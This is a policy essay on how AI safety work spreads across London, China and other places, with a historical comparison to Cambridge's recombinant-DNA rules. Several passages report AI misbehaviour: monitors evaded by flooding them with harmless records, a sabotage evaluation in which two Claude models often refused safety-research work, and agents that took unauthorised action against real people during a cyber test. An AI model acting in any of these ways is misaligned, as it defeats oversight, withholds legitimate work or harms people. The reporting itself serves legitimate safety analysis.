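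A safety organisation in London that tests other companies' models can bring its own method without becoming another competitor, because it has no model to launch. But it sees only what the labs show it, and it can't impose legal duties on them, though a government may act on its findings.

A lab that moved from San Francisco to Singapore might keep its methods and most of its staff. Many of the rules on its models would still apply if it kept offering the models in the same places. But employees who moved with it would lose California's protection against noncompetes, and probably SB 53's protection for whistleblowers. They would also live far from their friends at other labs. Other governments might then offer lighter rules to attract the next lab.

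| Change | Contact between labs | Variety of method | Legal duties | Competitive pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branch office of an existing lab | More | Little change | New employment law for local staff | No new rival |
| Independent lab elsewhere | Less than between neighbours | More, unless it copies | Depend mostly on where it offers its models | One more rival |
| Safety organisation elsewhere | Depends on the access labs give it | More | None, unless a government acts on its findings | No new rival |
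| Existing lab moves to another legal system | Less, if its staff move too | Little change | New employment law; many rules on models still apply | Governments may compete to be lenient |

### Offices and partnerships that carry knowledge

Branch offices can pass knowledge over long distances, at least when the people in them do research. Giroud, Liu and Mueller (2024), in *Innovation Spillovers across U.S. Tech Clusters*, found that 80.7% of American inventors work for firms that also have inventors in other tech clusters. They asked whether a plant benefits when one of those distant clusters grows.

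Two plants in Silicon Valley might work in the same field but belong to different firms, one with inventors in Boston and the other with inventors in Seattle. If other companies in Boston hire more inventors, only the first plant has colleagues there who might hear about their work. Giroud and colleagues compared plants in the same city, field and year, so a good year for the whole of Silicon Valley could not explain a difference between the two.

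Doubling the number of other firms' inventors in these connected clusters was associated with about 1.5% more patents per inventor at the plant. That effect is small, but plants' connections vary widely, and giving a plant at the 25th percentile the connections of one at the 75th would raise its patents per inventor by 8.2%. Nemecek's *Recent research* reports the range from an earlier version of the study. The best-connected plants had links to an average of 11.3 clusters and more than 8,000 outside inventors, while the least connected had links to one cluster and 32 outside inventors.

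The effect was just as strong when Giroud and colleagues left out connected clusters within 500 miles, but it disappeared when a firm had a plant in the distant cluster and no inventors there. The researchers describe inventors as "antennas" who understand what they hear locally and can pass it on to colleagues by email or video call.

If AI labs work the same way, a San Francisco lab would learn very little about safety testing from a sales office in London, but it could learn a lot from the 60 or so safety researchers Anthropic employs there. However, the plants in the study were picking up knowledge that made them more productive, and a lab might be less eager to adopt a safety test that delayed a rival's launch. San Francisco's ideas also reach London through these offices, so the more of them there are, the less independent London's methods are likely to be.

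Firms without a distant office can form partnerships instead. Whittington, Owen-Smith and Powell (2009), in *Networks, Propinquity, and Innovation in Knowledge-intensive Industries*, studied 371 American biotechnology firms from 1989 to 1999. They measured how near each firm was to others in the industry and how central it was in the industry's network of formal alliances. A firm was more central if its partners, wherever they were, were well connected themselves.

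Among firms of average network centrality, those with many neighbours produced about 21% more patents than the most isolated ones. But isolated firms gained more from becoming central, and above roughly the 83rd percentile of centrality they produced more patents than the clustered firms.

Being near universities, research institutes and teaching hospitals brought firms no clear benefit by itself, but it became more valuable as a firm became more central. Whittington and colleagues suggest that using basic science and managing distant partners may require the same abilities. AI labs near a public testing body might likewise learn much more from it if they already work closely with others in the field.

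Having many neighbours also no longer mattered by itself once the researchers accounted for region. Firms in Boston, San Diego and the San Francisco Bay Area produced about 30% more patents than similar firms outside any cluster, while those in younger centres, such as Seattle and Philadelphia, had no clear advantage. Whittington and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the dense alliances among firms in the three established regions.

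Gathering people in one city to create a new AI hub may therefore achieve little if their organisations don't work together. However, the evidence is only a correlation. The study allowed for each firm's earlier patents, but promising firms may still have attracted better partners. The study also measured inventions rather than safety precautions.

### London as a second centre

London has a frontier lab, branch offices of several others, and safety organisations, including the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. The institute grew out of a task force that the British government announced in April 2023. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes how strongly the British example influenced the institutes that the United States announced in November 2023 and Japan set up in February 2024. All three were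 technical bodies that focused on testing and had no regulatory powers. This way of organising safety work spread from London to Washington and Tokyo in less than a year.

It is less clear whether researchers in London work on different problems from researchers in the Bay Area, as *There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs* asserts. Possible examples from the AI Security Institute's list of its work include studies of how AI persuades people, whether chatbots misinform voters, and whether AI systems admit to being AI when asked. In 2025, Google DeepMind added manipulation to its framework, and OpenAI removed persuasion from the main risks in its own.

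So London may pay more attention to how AI influences people, though two organisations are weak evidence. AISI may also have chosen these subjects because it is part of a government, which has elections to protect, rather than because it is in London. Much of its other work is similar to work done in Berkeley or San Francisco, including tests of cyberattacks, biological risks, cheating, and ways to control a model that may be working against its developers.

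The AI Security Institute hired technical experts from leading industry and academic labs, and its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, so its methods are probably only partly independent of the AI labs' own. They could still catch some flaws that the labs miss. In the five-lab example, a second independent method greatly reduced the chance that every lab missed a flaw.

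The best evidence that a London method has reached the Bay Area is Inspect, software from the AI Security Institute (AISI) for running and scoring tests on AI models and keeping detailed records. AISI made it free for anyone to use in 2024. In June 2026 AISI's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook* quoted a staff member at METR, in Berkeley, who called Inspect "absolutely central" to its evaluations. METR had built its own testing platform on Inspect. Apollo Research, a safety organisation with roots in London, tried Inspect for three months and then abandoned its own system because Inspect had features that would have taken months to build.

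Inspect spread because it saves evaluators work. Labs don't have that incentive to adopt a test that delays a launch, so Inspect's success doesn't show that a safety norm has spread across the Atlantic. Relying on Inspect may even make evaluations less varied. Evaluators can write their own tests in it, but if the software recorded or scored something wrongly, METR, Apollo and several governments might all make the same mistake. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, hope that Inspect will become the industry standard, which would make it cheaper to start a testing company but would also increase this risk.

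AISI has also done work that could reveal the flaw in the monitoring test. In July 2026 it published early lessons from trying to defeat frontier labs' internal monitors. An outside team attacking a monitor might think of flooding it with harmless records even if nobody at the labs had.

The institute needs access to a model to test it before release. For *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues had access to an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. They tested whether it and three other models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside a lab. They confirmed no cases of sabotage, although two of the Claude models often refused to engage with safety research.

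Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that AISI relies on the labs' goodwill, because it has no legal power to make them share a model. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that the White House wanted to ensure American systems were secure before partners received them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes a blunter reason: "because they're American companies". Anthropic had now declined to submit a model to the institute for the second time in a month, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026).

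AISI regained its access after 17 days. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) described the change as a softer American stance on international safety work. AISI had announced a San Francisco office in 2024, but being in the same city as OpenAI and Anthropic did not prevent it from losing access after a request from Washington. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the American government had already begun to decide which companies could use the two labs' new models.

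Britain could pass a law requiring labs to give the AI Security Institute (AISI) access. The law would be easiest to enforce against Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters there. But AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) said that the institute was not seeking to mandate requirements. AISI wanted to help the industry agree on good practice, which could later inform formal standards.

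### Chinese labs

Distance, language, law and politics separate Chinese labs from San Francisco, but published safety practices have still reached them. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Z.ai, made joint safety promises that closely resembled the Seoul commitments, according to the Carnegie Endowment. DeepSeek's 2025 Nature paper on its R1 model included results on public safety tests. One test used hostile prompts that Anthropic had released, so DeepSeek's staff could run it without knowing anyone at Anthropic.

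Published frontier safety frameworks have been slower to spread to China. Distance from San Francisco can't be the main reason, because METR's December 2025 list of companies with such frameworks includes Naver in South Korea and G42 in Abu Dhabi. A likelier reason is that Chinese labs answer first to their own government, which has asked them for other things.

Contact between people is harder to arrange. Governments' AI institutes compare methods through an international network, but the ten members listed by the AI Security Institute (2026) include Kenya and Singapore and not China. The network completed its first guidance on good practice in July 2026. China has its own AI Safety Network, but in 2024 Araujo and colleagues found too little published information about it to tell easily what it did. Chinese noncompetes may also discourage researchers from moving to a foreign competitor.

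Outsiders can still examine many Chinese models, because labs such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai let anyone download them. AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested the cyber abilities of Moonshot's Kimi K3 without special access. These models are easier to inspect than most American ones, but testing them reveals little about what the labs do before a release. An evaluator can discover that a model floods its monitor, but not whether the lab knew this when it released the model.

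These tests also show how much competitive pressure a distant lab can exert. AISI found that on cyber tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If a San Francisco lab delayed its next model by six months for more testing, freely available Chinese models might match its current one before the new one came out. Its managers would feel this pressure even if they got on well with nearby labs.

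Chinese labs may well have different blind spots from American ones, because their researchers have less contact with San Francisco. This difference would help most if labs warned each other about what they found. The planned channel between the American and Chinese governments is only for incidents that have already happened. A channel for sharing failed tests could prevent some incidents, though each government might worry that the other would use the details to attack its models.

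### Cambridge and recombinant DNA

A frontier lab might also move if it disliked its local rules. The history of genetic engineering in Cambridge, Massachusetts, offers some evidence on whether strict rules drive companies away.

In the early 1970s biologists learned how to join DNA from different organisms, creating what they called recombinant DNA. Some worried about creating dangerous microbes, and in 1975 they met at Asilomar, California, to discuss how to continue safely. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much American medical research, issued guidelines in June 1976. That same month a newspaper story about a laboratory planned at Harvard alarmed the mayor of Cambridge, Alfred Vellucci. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) describes what followed.

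Cambridge stopped all recombinant DNA work for three months and set up a review board whose members included clerical workers, physicians and a former mayor. The board heard 75 hours of testimony and decided unanimously that the research could go ahead under rules slightly stricter than the federal ones, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. In February 1977, the city's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant Molecule Technology* made the NIH guidelines compulsory and added local requirements, such as safety training rules that went further than the NIH's and a ban on the experiments that called for the strictest containment.

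These rules did send some work elsewhere. Harvard biologists borrowed space at other institutions while they waited for their laboratory. Walter Gilbert, a Harvard chemist who helped found the biotechnology company Biogen, went to Britain to do gene-cloning experiments because he feared a delay in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

Yet in 1980 Biogen chose Cambridge for its American laboratory. One of its investors had warned it about the city's rules and suggested neighbouring cities. But its American advisers insisted on being close to Harvard or MIT, and the company preferred known rules to uncertainty in places that had not yet debated the issue. It even told the city that a 1978 ordinance had accidentally repealed the 1977 one, then helped revise the rules. Biogen accepted inspections, health monitoring and fees, but resisted a full annual review of its permit because it didn't want to spend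 millions on a building that the city might soon stop it from using.

Another company, the Genetics Institute, tried to open in Somerville, which borders Cambridge and had no rules. Residents objected, and the city considered banning the work completely. The company then opened a laboratory in Boston, where residents also protested and the city drew up rules much like those in Cambridge. In 1982 it settled in Cambridge. Lenders also came to like the rules, and asked for proof of the city's approval because a late protest could delay a building they had paid for.

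*Local recombinant DNA ordinance* (Lipson and Chalfen, 2000) reports that more than 40 companies and other organisations in Cambridge worked with recombinant DNA by 2000. By 2024, ninety communities in the Boston area had their own rules, many of them encouraged by the industry's trade group.

So strict local rules need not drive an industry away, particularly if they are predictable. But the rules didn't create the cluster by themselves. MIT's *Beneath the biotech boom* (2025) says companies also came for the people at the local universities. In the Bay Area, Genentech and Cetus chose sites outside Berkeley partly to avoid regulation there. When Cetus's new city passed rules anyway, the company stayed and hoped nobody would enforce them. The region also became a major biotechnology centre, so an industry can grow where companies avoid the rules too.

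The Cambridge board also noticed problems the experts had overlooked. Biologists had mostly thought about containing microbes inside the laboratory, while residents wanted to know what went down the drain. The board discovered that many buildings near Biogen's site had wooden sewer pipes that were more than a century old and often leaked into basements. Biogen agreed to sterilise its waste before releasing it. If the staff of neighbouring AI labs overlook the same problem, people outside the profession may be able to find it without anyone having to move.

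Two differences weaken the comparison between AI and recombinant DNA. A leaking laboratory mainly threatened its neighbours, so the city had a strong reason to act and could inspect the building. An AI lab in San Francisco can train a model in another state, and the model can do harm anywhere. Biologists also became less worried about recombinant DNA as they gained experience with it, which made the rules easier to accept, whereas many AI researchers have become more worried over time.

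The rules in Cambridge were also fairly secure. In the mid-1980s the state's highest court ruled in a toxic chemicals case that federal law did not override stricter local health rules. American state AI laws are less secure because the White House wants Congress to override them. A lab that expects California's rules to disappear may not value them for their predictability.

### What spreading out would cost

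Safety researchers who work far from a lab may find it harder to learn how its models behave. The economist Enrico Moretti calculated that the United States would produce about 11% fewer patents a year if its inventors were spread more equally across cities, according to Route Fifty's *Why U.S. Tech Inventors Are So Highly Clustered* (2019). He also found that when Kodak declined in Rochester, New York, inventors at other companies there became 20% to 32% less productive. By analogy, if a large lab left San Francisco, the safety researchers who stayed might do worse work.

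Patents may be a poor guide here, because inventors who repeat each other's work lose the race to patent it, whereas it is useful for safety researchers to check each other's tests independently. Safety organisations elsewhere can also recruit people who would never have moved to San Francisco. *There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs* argues that experienced professionals with settled lives are often in this position. It also acknowledges that a new hub needs organisers who could be doing other valuable work, and that few people will join until others are already there.

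Adding independent labs would make agreements harder to keep. If each lab independently has a 0.9 chance of keeping a promise to delay its next model, the chance that they all keep it is 0.59 (0.9^5) with five labs and 0.35 with ten. Labs would also have more relationships to maintain, since five labs form 10 pairs and ten form 45.

This objection applies to new labs, but not to branch offices or safety organisations, which don't add anyone who could break the promise. Distant safety organisations might make promises easier to keep if they can check what labs are doing. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think AISI could act as an honest broker because it belongs to neither the United States nor China, though the American request in September showed how easily it could lose the access it would need. Governments are also trying to make distance matter less. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI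 security partnership* (2026) commits the two countries' institutes to sharing information and exploring staff exchanges and joint evaluations.

Testing dangerous models in more places creates more opportunities for accidents. In 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during one of its routine cyber tests. AISI then tightened its security. A small new evaluator might have less money for precautions and less practice at spotting an accident. It could limit the danger by testing models on the lab's systems, but it would then depend on the lab's security and might find it harder to keep its methods secret from the lab.

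A lab might also threaten to leave in order to win weaker rules. Genentech's choice of site shows that companies sometimes move to avoid regulation, and AI labs that rent their computing power have little heavy equipment to leave behind. Governments can make leaving less tempting by basing a lab's obligations on where it offers its models, as the EU does, because the lab then has to give up customers to escape them. This works only for large markets, since labs might stop offering their newest models in a small country that imposed the same obligations.

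Rules that protect employees are harder to defend in this way, because they usually depend on where people work. A lab could keep its customers in California while moving its safety team to a country with strict noncompetes and weak protection for whistleblowers. Much the same laws would apply to its models, but the people most likely to object to a skipped test would find it harder to report the problem or leave for another lab. Some might refuse to move, and they could find work at another lab in San Francisco.
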